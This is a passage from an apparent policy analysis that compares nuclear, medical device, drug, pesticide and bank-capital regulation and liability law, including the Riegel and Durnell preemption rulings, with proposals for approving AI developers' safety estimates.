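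3. For proposals that survive, the staff must show that the change would substantially increase protection and that the benefit justifies the cost.

In an example with invented figures, a plant has 20 years left to run, and a core damage accident there would do $10 billion of damage to property and expose the surrounding population to a total radiation dose of 1 million person-rem. (If 1,000 people each receive a dose of one rem, the total is 1,000 person-rem.) The NRC's actual value for a person-rem is $5,200, which the American Institute of Physics (AIP) gives as an example of a threshold for spending on dose reduction. The accident would therefore cost $15.2 billion, made up of $10 billion for property and $5.2 billion for radiation exposure. This calculation ignores discounting.

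A modification that cuts the chance of core damage by 2 in 100,000 per year avoids about $6 million of expected harm over the 20 years. If a manager lets it through the screen, the NRC could require it at a cost of $5 million but not at $20 million. A modification that cuts the chance by only 1 in 2 million per year avoids about $152,000 of expected harm. If it cost $50,000, its benefit would be about three times its cost, but the screen would normally stop it before anyone compared the two. A jury in a negligence case might well find an operator careless for skipping it.

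The safety goals have helped to stop proposed requirements. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, the NRC's staff recommended filters for the emergency vents of 31 American reactors with similar containment designs. The staff's calculations didn't justify the cost, so they relied on benefits they couldn't quantify. The commission ordered stronger vents in 2013 but decided in 2015 not to require filters, after further analysis put the cancer risk to neighbors far below the safety goal. The goals don't always prevent new requirements, though. In 2012 the commission ordered every plant to prepare backup equipment for a disaster like Fukushima. It justified the order as a matter of adequate protection, a standard that has no numerical definition and requires no cost test.

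The goals also measure only deaths. Fukushima forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, but its radiation killed few people if any, so an accident like it would barely count toward them. The advisory committee discussed the loss of farmland and water supplies in 1980 but proposed no goal for either. A risk tolerance for AI that covered only deaths would leave out an attack that shut down a country's banks for a week.

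### Estimates that come from the operators

The government chose the goals, but operators produce most of the estimates used to judge whether a plant meets them. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, compared the Sequoyah and Watts Bar plants in Tennessee, which have the same design and owner. In the original calculations, an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar than at Sequoyah. After some recalculation, the ratio fell to two. An uncertainty of that size could determine whether a plant meets the core damage target.

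An operator can also mislead the agency. In 2001 the NRC suspected cracks in the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and its staff drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year. The operator, FirstEnergy, argued that its past inspections and the low estimated risk justified waiting, and the agency let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC later estimated that the chance of core damage over the preceding year had been about 6 in 1,000, 60 times the target. In 2006 FirstEnergy admitted that its employees had made false statements to the agency, and it paid $28 million.

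In July 2026, the NRC proposed relying more on such estimates. Operators could use numerical risk results to show that a change to a plant causes no "more than minimal increase" in risk, a test for whether they need the agency's approval first. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, explains in *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* that operators with an acceptable program for validating their methods could also change methods that the NRC previously had to review.

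### Dose limits in court

In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), its first decision on how federal nuclear regulation affects lawsuits, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that federal control of nuclear safety did not bar punitive damages under state law. Karen Silkwood, a laboratory worker at a plutonium plant in Oklahoma, was contaminated in November 1974 and died in a car crash days later. Her father sued Kerr-McGee for the contamination. The company argued that it had largely complied with federal rules, but the jury awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. Congress had reserved safety regulation for the federal government while assuming that victims could still sue under state law, and the Court's majority accepted the tension between the two. The parties later settled for $1.38 million.

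In 1988, with claims from Three Mile Island still in the courts, Congress amended the federal statute on nuclear liability to make lawsuits over nuclear accidents a federal matter. Courts would still decide them under state law, unless it was inconsistent with the statute. The amendments left open whether a state jury could demand more care than the NRC did.

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, answered in 1995 that it could not. Federal law determined the operators' duty, which was to keep radiation beyond the plant's boundary within the federal limits. According to ELR's *In re TMI* (1995), a summary in the Environmental Law Reporter, the court reasoned that the limits represented regulators' considered judgment of how much radiation the public may receive. The plaintiffs also wanted to rely on a separate federal duty to keep doses as far below the limits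 as was reasonable. The court refused, because juries would then be deciding what level of radiation was permissible.

This ruling comes close to a full defense for an operator that stays within the limits. But the operators of Three Mile Island had exceeded them, so it helped the plaintiffs. They no longer had to persuade a jury that a particular pump or training program was inadequate, because the release itself breached the duty of care.

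The approved radiation limit made it easier for the plaintiffs to prove a breach, but they also had to prove that radiation from the accident caused their cancers, and the limit did not help them do that. The trial judge excluded most of their expert testimony about the doses they had received. Without it, as the Third Circuit later recounted, the judge ruled for the operators in 1996 against the first group of plaintiffs. The remaining claims later failed too.

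Other appeals courts have split on whether compliance with the federal limits is a defense. The Seventh Circuit had already held in *O'Conner v. Commonwealth Edison* (1994) that the limits define the duty, and the Eleventh Circuit agreed in 1998. In *Mazzocchio v. Cotter* (2024), a case about radioactive waste near St. Louis decided 36 years after Congress amended the statute, the Eighth Circuit held that the limits do not displace the state's standard of care. A company that obeys the same federal limit can therefore defeat a negligence claim in Pennsylvania but have to face a jury in Missouri.

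### The Price-Anderson Act

The statute behind these cases, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, limits what the nuclear industry can owe after an accident and guarantees that some money will be available. Each site with a large reactor carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors pay into a pool, up to about $166 million per reactor, with at most about $25 million due each year. With roughly 95 reactors, the insurance and the pool total about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and the act leaves Congress to consider further compensation. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme to the end of 2065.

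The liability limit is low compared with the cost of the worst accidents. Compensation payments for Fukushima have passed 10 trillion yen, about four times the limit. The limit therefore weakens an operator's incentive to take care, just as having too few assets weakens a developer's.

The pool gives each operator a reason to care about safety at other companies' plants, because it has to help pay for an accident at any of them. After Three Mile Island the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and rates them against standards that go beyond the NRC's rules. The industry's mutual insurer has used the ratings in setting premiums. A similar pool for AI would have far fewer members, but they could probably judge one another's safeguards better than a government could.

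A regulator's decision after an accident can affect victims' chances in court as much as its earlier approval can. If the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the act also makes operators give up some of their defenses, including the argument that they weren't negligent. In 1980 the NRC decided that Three Mile Island did not qualify, so the plaintiffs had to prove fault, and the dose limits became important.

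### The duty to go below the limit

U.S. dose limits are 5 rem per year for workers and 0.1 rem per year for the public. The NRC assumes that doses below these limits still carry some risk, because it bases its standards on the linear no-threshold model, in which any dose raises cancer risk in proportion to its size. Under a common estimate of 5 fatal cancers per 10,000 person-rem, each year at the public limit carries a 1 in 20,000 chance of a fatal cancer. That is 25 times the safety goal for cancer, but the goal applies to the average risk among people living near a plant, and few if any of them receive a dose near the limit.

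A second rule therefore requires operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Operators must plan work, add shielding and use other practical measures to reduce exposure, even when everyone's dose is already within the limit. In the worked example about AI developers, the limit corresponds to the approved risk level, and ALARA corresponds to the separate duty to keep reducing risk as safety gets cheaper.

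Under the two rules, the combined dose to workers at the average American reactor fell from nearly 800 person-rem in 1980 to less than 100 by the 2010s. The worker limit can't explain this drop, because the NRC declined in 1991 to lower it to an average of 2 rem per year, as an international expert body had recommended. According to the NRC, operators generally value a reduction in dose at significantly more than the agency's own figure. They may do so partly out of self-interest, since a worker who nears the limit can't take on more jobs in radioactive areas, and partly because of pressure from the industry's own ratings.

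The US government is now removing the second rule. A May 2025 executive order directed the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear model. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the Energy Department, which runs its own nuclear sites, had stopped using ALARA by July 2026. That month the NRC proposed deleting it too. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls the proposal potentially the most significant revision of the agency's radiation standards since 1991.

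The annual dose limits would generally stay the same, though operators could average workers' doses over several years and apply for higher limits on public doses in particular cases. The general duty would give way to specified precautions that operators would take as doses approached the limit. Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, expects inspectors to check whether a plant complies with the limits, not how ambitious its dose targets are. The proposal would also raise a separate standard for radioactive emissions from 10 to 25 millirem per year (a millirem is a thousandth of a rem). The critic Edwin Lyman singled out this change in Fortune (2026).

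The NRC's main argument is that operators have come to treat any available dose reduction as compulsory, "without a reasonable stopping point", at a cost that can exceed the benefit. This is a serious objection to open-ended duties, including a duty on AI developers to make their models as safe as reasonably possible. But in 2021 the NRC rejected petitions to drop ALARA, explaining that compliance depended on taking reasonable measures, not on reaching the lowest possible dose. It still interprets the rule that way but now says that operators do not apply it that way in practice. A cost threshold like the $5,200 figure could have set a stopping point while keeping the duty, but the NRC concluded that only clarifying ALARA would not be a lasting fix.

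No change in the science justifies treating the limit as safe. The proposal keeps a linear model and acknowledges that there is no consensus on a threshold below which radiation causes no cancer. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* makes this point against the proposal. The main pressure for the change came from the White House, which wants to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050. A regulator's standard can therefore loosen for political reasons even if companies don't capture the agency.

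The rule was still pending in late August (Brumfiel, 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*). The NRC completed its first major change to reactor regulations under the order in October. That was a separate rule on the use of test data from government reactor programs (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*).

The change will be an unusually good test of the ceiling effect if the NRC completes it, because the main limits will stay in place while the duty to go below them disappears. The incentive to go below them would be even weaker in the Third Circuit, where juries can't hold an operator to a stricter standard than the federal limits. The agency expects little change at existing plants, which may keep their current programs. It estimates that all its licensees together would save $9.5 million a year, which would be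 only about $100,000 per reactor even if hospitals and other users of radioactive material saved nothing. New reactors are a better place to look for a ceiling effect because their designers haven't yet decided how much shielding to pay for.

### The safety record

American reactors have run for about 4,000 reactor-years since 1986 without another accident like Three Mile Island. This record is good but too short to confirm that the plants meet the core damage target. If every reactor had exactly a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, 4,000 reactor-years would produce 0.4 accidents on average, and there would be a 67% chance of seeing none. If the true risk were five times higher, there would still be about a one in seven chance of seeing none. AI developers have a much shorter history, so counting catastrophes could not confirm an approved risk of 1 in 100,000 within any useful time.

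The record also does not isolate the effect of the safety goals, because operators faced NRC inspections, the ALARA duty, the industry's ratings and the prospect of losing an expensive reactor over the same period. The cleanup at Three Mile Island took 14 years and cost about $1 billion, and the damaged unit never ran again. Nuclear operators therefore have a strong reason to prevent a meltdown even where the law requires nothing more of them. AI developers have less of this incentive to go beyond legal requirements, because a model still works after it helps someone carry out an attack.

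## Medical devices, medicines and pesticides: when federal approval blocks lawsuits

The FDA judges medicines and high-risk medical devices one at a time, without numerical safety goals like the NRC's, and accepts more risk from products that do more good. The process is close to ratification, because the manufacturer proposes a design and a label and the agency accepts or refuses them. For the riskiest devices, approval also blocks most lawsuits by injured patients. In June 2026 the Supreme Court gave similar protection to pesticide labels, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves.

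### How the FDA approves a device

In 1976, Congress gave the FDA power to review medical devices before they are sold. It did so after doctors linked the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive that about 2.2 million American women had used, to serious infections and 16 deaths. The strictest form of review, premarket approval, is meant for devices such as pacemakers and replacement heart valves.

The manufacturer submits an application, usually several volumes long, with the known studies of the device's safety and effectiveness, a full description of its components and manufacturing methods, and a proposed label. The FDA can ask for more data or consult outside experts. It spends an average of 1,200 hours on each application, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008). The agency must weigh the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury, so it can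 approve a very dangerous device for patients who have no better option. It once allowed a heart pump for children even though fewer than half of the children who used it survived.

After approval, the manufacturer needs permission for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. It must also report new studies, deaths and serious injuries. The FDA must withdraw approval if it finds the device unsafe when used as labeled.

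### The reasoning in *Riegel*

During Charles Riegel's heart surgery in 1996, his doctor inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter inside a heavily calcified artery, although the label advised against using it in such arteries. The doctor also inflated it to 10 atmospheres, above the label's limit of eight. The catheter burst, and Riegel needed an emergency bypass. He and his wife sued Medtronic under New York law, claiming that it had designed, made and labeled the catheter badly. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval in 1994.

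The 1976 act forbids states to impose any safety "requirement" on a device that is "different from, or in addition to" a federal one. The Court ruled for Medtronic by eight votes to one, as the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2012) recounts. It reasoned as follows:

1. Premarket approval imposes federal requirements on the particular device, because the manufacturer must make it almost exactly as the approved application describes.
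2. State tort duties are requirements too. A company loses a negligence or strict liability case only if it has broken a legal duty, and the prospect of paying damages changes how companies behave.
3. The Riegels wanted a catheter that was safer than the approved one, or labeled differently. New York's duties, as they described them, therefore differed from the federal requirements or added to them.
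4. Federal law therefore preempted the claims.

Patients can still sue a manufacturer that broke the FDA's rules, for example by departing from the approved design. In that case the state duty is "parallel" to the federal one and adds nothing to it.

The second step was the most contested, because Congress hadn't mentioned lawsuits. States such as California had begun approving devices themselves, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the lone dissenter, thought Congress had meant to displace only such schemes. She found it hard to believe that Congress would, without comment, take away patients' means of compensation in a law passed to protect them. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with her about the history but voted with the majority because of the law's wording. In 1997 the FDA's chief counsel wrote that approval and liability "usually operate independently", but by 2008 the agency supported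 Medtronic.

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, also defended the result on policy grounds. He argued that a safer catheter may be less effective, and that a jury sees the patient the device injured but not the patients it saved, while the FDA has to consider both.

The ruling blocks strict liability claims as well as negligence claims, so preemption can protect a company even from claims that don't depend on how careful it was. The Riegels also argued that a general duty of care was not a requirement "with respect to" devices because it applies to every product, but the Court rejected this too. A federal AI law that displaced state "requirements" could therefore block ordinary negligence suits unless Congress expressly exempted them.

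### Lightly reviewed devices and medicines

Most devices never go through premarket approval. A manufacturer can instead show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, a route known as 510(k) after a section of the law. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices this way and gave premarket approval to only 32.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed a patient to sue over a pacemaker that had reached the market through 510(k) review, which took an average of 20 hours at the time. The FDA had compared the pacemaker with an older device and had never decided whether either was safe. The other federal rules that Medtronic relied on applied to almost all devices. Because neither the review nor these rules imposed a requirement specific to that pacemaker, federal law did not preempt the lawsuit.

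By the same reasoning, an AI developer might gain strong protection from lawsuits if a regulator examined the safeguards for a particular model and required the developer to keep them exactly as approved. It would gain little if the regulator only confirmed that the developer had published a safety framework.

New medicines get a demanding review, but the law on prescription drugs has no clause like the one applied in *Riegel*. *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) concerned Diana Levine, a Vermont musician who lost part of an arm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug. The label warned that the drug could cause gangrene if it entered an artery, but it didn't rule out the riskier injection method the clinic used. The manufacturer, Wyeth, argued that it couldn't obey both the FDA and a Vermont jury. The Court rejected this argument by six votes to three, because FDA rules let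 a manufacturer strengthen a warning without waiting for approval, and Wyeth had no clear evidence that the agency would have rejected a stronger warning.

Two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, the Court reached the opposite result for generic drugs. Makers of generics must copy the brand-name label and can't strengthen it on their own, so federal law preempts claims that they should have done so. As a result, patients who take a generic usually can't sue over a missing warning, even though they could if they had taken the identical brand-name pill.

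Victims' ability to sue can therefore depend on whether a company may improve on the approved version without permission. If an AI law let developers tighten approved safeguards at any time, courts would have less reason to find that a negligence verdict conflicts with the approval. Developers would have a stronger argument for preemption if the law required permission for every change.

### Michigan's shield for approved drugs

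A law that Michigan passed in 1995 gave drug makers the protection that federal law didn't. A manufacturer wasn't liable for an FDA-approved drug if the drug and its label complied with the approval, unless the company had bribed officials or withheld information that would have changed the FDA's decision.

The exception for withheld information turned out to be hard to use. In 2001 the Supreme Court held in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* that punishing fraud on the FDA is the FDA's job, so patients can't sue over it under state law. The federal appeals court that covers Michigan concluded in 2004 that patients could use the exception only if the federal government had found fraud.

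The shield even protected companies from lawsuits by the state. Michigan's attorney general sued Merck to recover public money spent on Vioxx, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks. In 2011, a state appeals court held that the shield barred the suit. Merck had agreed in 2007 to create a $4.85 billion fund to settle patients' claims. Michigan repealed the shield in 2023.

These cases are strong evidence that a compliance defense protects companies in court, but they can't show whether it makes drugs more dangerous. Michigan has about 3% of the US population, and manufacturers sell the same pill with the same label in every state. If lawsuits over a drug would cost its maker $100 million nationwide, the Michigan shield would save it about $3 million. Even if that slightly weakened the company's incentive to make the drug safer, patients in Ohio would take the same drug, so comparing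 the two states wouldn't show the effect. The repeal can't show it either, because it also changed only a small share of manufacturers' liability for drugs sold nationwide.

### What happened when vaccine makers stopped facing most lawsuits

A national liability shield gives a better test. Philipson and colleagues argued that where FDA standards already determine safety, damages raise prices without improving it, and they looked for this effect in vaccines. Vaccine lawsuits multiplied before 1988, and prices rose rapidly. Another economist, Richard Manning, compared two childhood vaccines that differed only in whether they included the whooping cough component, which had attracted the lawsuits. He estimated that liability accounted for up to 90% of the price of the vaccine that included it.

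In 1988 the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program sharply reduced manufacturers' liability and began paying people injured by vaccines from a fund financed by a vaccine tax. The change should have lowered prices either way, but it should have lowered safety only if lawsuits had been making vaccines safer than the FDA's standards already made them. Philipson and colleagues found that prices fell, but found no evidence that vaccines became less safe.

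This is some of the best evidence for a liability shield. It also counts somewhat against the ceiling effect, because manufacturers introduced a whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects in the United States in the 1990s, when they already had the shield. But public health officials wanted that vaccine, and Japan had used a similar one since 1981, so the companies had reasons to sell it that were unrelated to liability.

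The program also differs from a simple liability shield because injured people still receive compensation. Vaccines are a small group of products that doctors give to millions of healthy people under close government supervision. The result may apply to other products that an agency supervises as closely, but it doesn't show that a liability shield is harmless where the agency's review is weak.

### Devices before and after *Riegel*

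*Riegel* protected devices with premarket approval but left 510(k) devices exposed, so the two types can be compared. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020 and matched their FDA applications with large groups of federal lawsuits. After 2008, litigation over devices with premarket approval fell significantly compared with litigation over high-risk 510(k) devices. The ruling reduced lawsuits even though plaintiffs' lawyers had tried to get around it, for example by alleging manufacturing defects.

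Galasso and Luo also found signs that lawsuits make devices safer. Devices introduced during litigation had fewer reports of deaths and injuries than those introduced before it, and such reports made up a smaller share of all their problem reports. The improvement was larger for devices introduced after the litigation ended. Companies also directed more of their patents toward safety while lawsuits were under way.

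Lawsuits also delayed new devices. During active litigation, which typically lasted about seven years, a company was about 40% less likely to apply to introduce a device in the affected category. Applications recovered after the cases ended, and those in other product categories didn't fall. Some of the delay may not have helped safety, because companies feared that plaintiffs would use a redesign as proof that the old design was defective.

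If *Riegel* reduced lawsuits and lawsuits lead to safer devices, then *Riegel* probably removed some pressure to make devices safer. But this is an inference, because Galasso and Luo compared safety in periods with and without litigation, not in the years before and after 2008. They also didn't know how often doctors used each device, so a fall in deaths could mean that a device was safer, fewer patients received it, or doctors stopped using it on the sickest patients.

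*Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) studied the effect of the ruling more directly. After *Riegel*, approvals in high-risk product categories rose relative to approvals in low-risk ones. Companies apparently became more willing to sell risky devices once they were no longer liable for many of the injuries. Physicians also changed how they used devices, which is consistent with the ruling having shifted liability from manufacturers to physicians. An increase in risky devices isn't necessarily bad, since some of them may save patients whom safer devices can't help. The study does show that companies respond to a liability shield, contrary to the suspicion that liability law is too erratic to affect their decisions.

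Lawsuits also depend on what the regulator makes public. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let manufacturers of certain devices file summary reports of problems in a nonpublic database. It received 5.8 million reports this way, compared with 8.2 million in its public database. Galasso and Luo found that only the public reports made litigation more likely. Incident reports about AI models would probably help plaintiffs as little as the FDA's hidden reports did if only a regulator could read them.

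Horvath argues in *Medical Device Dangers* that manufacturers have to pay for research into the risks of their devices, and that lawsuits give them a reason to do so. Protecting manufacturers from lawsuits can therefore deprive the regulator of evidence it needs to judge whether its approval was right.

### The pesticide statute and *Bates v. Dow*

The federal pesticide statute, FIFRA, requires manufacturers to register each product with the EPA before selling it. The manufacturer proposes a label, and the EPA decides whether the warnings are adequate and whether the product, used as directed, would do unreasonable harm to people or the environment. After registration, the manufacturer must use the approved label and generally can't change it without permission.

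Two provisions of the federal pesticide statute are hard to reconcile. Under the first, registration is never a defense to an offense under the statute, such as selling a "misbranded" pesticide, one whose label is false or lacks a necessary warning. The second bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones.

The U.S. Supreme Court (2005) first tried to reconcile these in *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences*. Twenty-nine Texas peanut farmers claimed Strongarm, a weedkiller Dow had sold them, severely damaged their crops. The label recommended Strongarm wherever peanuts were grown, but the farmers said Dow should have known it would stunt peanuts in their alkaline soil. The Court held that the statute doesn't block claims about a product's design, manufacture or testing, because those claims don't concern labeling. A claim about the label can proceed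 if the duty under state law is equivalent to the federal ban on misbranding. The justices sent the labeling claims back for a lower court to make that comparison.

For the next two decades, most courts that considered the question let cancer patients sue over pesticide labels. They reasoned that a state duty to warn of serious risks was equivalent to the federal duty to include necessary warnings.

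### *Monsanto v. Durnell*

John Durnell used Roundup, Monsanto's weedkiller, for about 20 years and then developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. The EPA registered Roundup in 1974 and has never required a cancer warning for its main ingredient, glyphosate. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as a probable human carcinogen in 2015. Monsanto and its parent company, Bayer, deny any link, News From The States reported. A Missouri jury found that Monsanto should have warned Durnell and awarded him $1.25 million.

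On June 25, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled seven to two for Monsanto in *Monsanto Company v. John L. Durnell*, reversing the Missouri judgment and sending the case back to the state court. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion held that the approved label is a federal requirement because the manufacturer must use it. A verdict that Monsanto should have added a cancer warning would impose a different requirement, so the statute preempts it. Kavanaugh relied heavily on *Riegel*, which had interpreted almost the same words.

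The majority also had to explain *Bates* and the provision that registration is no defense. According to Texas A&M AgriLife's *US Supreme Court* (2026), it distinguished *Bates* because the EPA reviews whether a pesticide is safe but not whether it works as advertised, so the peanut farmers had not been challenging anything the agency had decided. Hjelmaas's *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* explains that the majority read the no-defense provision as preserving only the EPA's own power to enforce the statute. The majority added that Monsanto was relying on the EPA's specific judgment that no cancer warning was needed, not just on registration itself.

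Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch. She argued that the federal requirement is the continuing ban on misbranded pesticides, and that the EPA's approval is only a judgment, possibly mistaken or out of date, that a label complies. An approved label can't be all that federal law requires, she reasoned, if registration can't excuse misbranding. She also argued that the Court in *Bates* would have had no reason to order a comparison of state and federal duties if label approval determined what federal law requires.

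The dissent's reading better explains the no-defense provision, while the majority's better explains the rule that a manufacturer can't change its label without permission. For AI law, the disagreement shows that a general statement that approval is no defense may do little to preserve lawsuits. A legislature that wants them to continue would do better to preserve them expressly, as California, New York and Illinois did.

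Monsanto had already settled more than 100,000 Roundup claims for about $11 billion, an average of roughly $110,000, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026). In July 2026 about 65,000 cases were still pending in state courts and 4,000 in federal court. A Missouri judge had preliminarily approved a $7.25 billion class settlement. The ruling greatly strengthened Monsanto's bargaining position in the remaining cases, though plaintiffs can still argue that Roundup's design was defective or its advertising misleading.

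Lawyers disagree about how broadly the decision applies. The Regulatory Review's article treats it as a narrow reading of one clause in one statute. The law firm Dechert expects it to affect over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and certain foods, because the statutes that cover them have similar clauses. Both views could be right, since even a narrow reading of the clause could affect many industries if their statutes use similar wording.

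### Monsanto's influence on the evidence

The *Durnell* ruling makes the EPA's judgment decisive, so it matters how the agency reached it. Like an AI developer, a pesticide company supplies most of the safety tests itself.

In 1985 EPA scientists classified glyphosate as a possible human carcinogen because some mice in a study for Monsanto developed kidney tumors. A pathologist Monsanto hired re-examined the tissue and reported a tumor in an untreated mouse too, which made the pattern look more like chance. The EPA's outside advisers found the evidence inconclusive, and the agency asked for a new mouse study. Monsanto objected, saying it saw no scientific reason to repeat the work, and the EPA eventually dropped the request. In 1991 the agency moved glyphosate to its category for chemicals with evidence that they don't cause cancer.

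Monsanto's own files, which became public through the Roundup lawsuits, contain more direct evidence of influence. In a 2015 email, a company scientist proposed that Monsanto write a paper on glyphosate for outside experts, who "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He said the company had handled an influential 2000 review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro the same way. That review had concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. The journal retracted it in late 2025, citing Monsanto's apparent undisclosed role in writing it and the review's reliance on the company's unpublished studies.

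In another 2015 email, a Monsanto employee described a conversation with Jess Rowland, who led the EPA committee assessing whether glyphosate causes cancer. According to the employee, Rowland offered to help stop a different federal health agency's review of glyphosate and said he should get a medal if he succeeded. That agency published a draft review in 2019.

Monsanto denies ghostwriting the 2000 review. It maintains that its scientists' contribution didn't amount to authorship and that the paper's acknowledgments disclosed their help. It also denies colluding with the EPA and points out that regulators around the world have independently found glyphosate safe to use. Regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union have concluded that it is unlikely to cause cancer. The EPA said after the retraction that it had never relied on the review for its conclusions.

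The emails show Monsanto trying to shape both the scientific literature and the officials' work, and the public learned of this because people sued. They don't show that glyphosate causes cancer, or that the EPA would have decided differently without Monsanto's efforts. *Durnell* now blocks the type of claim that had been most successful. People can still challenge the EPA directly, and in 2022 a federal appeals court set aside part of an EPA decision on glyphosate because the agency hadn't adequately supported its finding that the chemical was unlikely to cause cancer. But such cases examine the agency's reasoning and seldom give challengers access to the company's internal emails.

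Protection from lawsuits also gives companies more reason to influence the agency. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Holds FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims Challenging EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels* (2026) advises manufacturers to help the EPA consider a hazard by sending it studies showing that the risk is low. The advice is legal and sensible, and some of those studies will be good. But apart from its legal duty to report them, a company has no such reason to send the agency studies showing a higher risk.

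### How far approval of drugs resembles approval of AI models

People who want to license frontier AI often propose an "FDA for AI". *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines the comparison and defines the FDA's system as approval regulation, in which a company must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The regulator's power to refuse makes the tests informative, because a company that needs approval has to run the trials the agency wants.

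Drug companies have a strong reason to be honest with the FDA, because much of their future profit depends on products that it hasn't yet approved. AI developers release new products even more often than drug companies do, so they would have a similar reason to keep a regulator's trust.

Risk is much harder to measure for AI than for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug regulators usually know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how common they are from large trials. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true risk is probably below 1 in 1,000. A developer can give a model 3,000 hacking tasks, but the results won't show how many criminals will try to use the model or how much damage they will do. A regulator approving a developer's estimate of the probability of catastrophe would therefore have far weaker evidence than one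 approving a drug.

An AI regulator would also find it harder to define what it was approving. A drug is a particular molecule, while a model's risk depends on the software around it, the tools it can use and what other companies build with it.

Scalia's argument about juries is also weaker for AI. He assumed that the people at risk from a device were the people who might benefit from it, but many of the likely victims of an AI model are not its users.

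Approval also works best for products that stay the same. A heart valve can keep its approved design for years, but an AI developer may need to strengthen its filters within hours of discovering a new method of attack. If the developer had to wait for permission, as device makers must, the public would be exposed in the meantime, and under the reasoning in *Riegel* the developer would have stronger protection from liability.

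## Banks: regulators' approval of the banks' own risk models

Bank supervisors approve the methods banks use to estimate their own risk, and ratification for AI could take the same form. Under Basel II, a 2004 international accord, a large bank may use its own statistical models, once its supervisor has approved them, to calculate how much capital it needs. Capital is the part of a bank's funding, mostly shareholders' money, that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Shareholders usually want less of it, because the same profit on less capital is a higher return. A bank therefore gains from a low estimate of its own risk, much as an AI developer seeking approval would.

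### From an estimate to a capital requirement

The first Basel accord, in 1988, sorted loans into broad categories with fixed risk weights. Nearly all loans to companies had a weight of 100%, and a bank needed capital of at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets. A $100 million loan to a company therefore generally required $8 million of capital, however risky the company was. Basel II made the weight depend on the bank's estimates of how likely the borrower was to default, how much the borrower would owe at default, and how much of that the bank would lose, as Plosser and Santos explain in a presentation of *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*.

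The regulators wrote the formula that turns these estimates into a requirement. For a $100 million loan with a 1% estimated chance of default per year, and standard values for everything else, it works like this:

1. The formula converts 1% into the default rate for a year so bad that it should come once in a thousand years, which is 14%.
2. It subtracts the original 1%, because the bank should cover ordinary losses from interest and reserves. That leaves 13%.
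3. It multiplies this by 45%, the share of the loan that the bank would lose in a default, to get 5.9%.
4. It adds about a quarter to allow for the loan's length of two and a half years. The result is 7.4%, or $7.4 million.

| Estimated chance of default per year | Default rate in the very bad year | Capital for a $100 million loan |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19% | $9.2 million |
| 1% | 14% | $7.4 million |
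| 0.5% | 10% | $5.6 million |
| 0.25% | 6% | $4.0 million |

A bank that lowers its estimate from 1% to 0.5% needs $1.8 million less capital, or it can keep the $7.4 million and lend about $133 million instead of $100 million. The supervisor can penalize the bank if it later finds that the bank understated the risk. The bank therefore has to weigh lower capital requirements now against higher penalties later, as *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) describes.

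### Estimated and actual defaults

German banks moved to the new system one portfolio at a time. According to a summary from the Cato Institute, the supervisor certified each portfolio's model separately and withheld approval until it was satisfied that the model was reliable. A bank could therefore have some loans under approved models and others still under the standard approach. Behn, Haselmann and Vig compared the two groups loan by loan in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*.

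A 2014 version of the study found that the default rates banks estimated for regulation were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates. With a gap of 1 point, a bank might report a default rate of 1% when the actual rate was 2%. In the example above, it would then hold about a fifth less capital than the formula was meant to require. Loans made under approved models defaulted more often and lost more money than loans under the standard approach, yet they had significantly lower risk weights. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier.

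The period included the financial crisis, and a model built for an average year will predict too few defaults in a bad one, but the crisis also hit the loans under the standard approach, and those defaulted less. A more serious limitation is that portfolios were not assigned to the two groups at random. Banks may have first used models for the portfolios where they would save the most capital. The supervisor's caution should have had the opposite effect, by approving the most reliable models first, so it is striking that the approved models still did badly.

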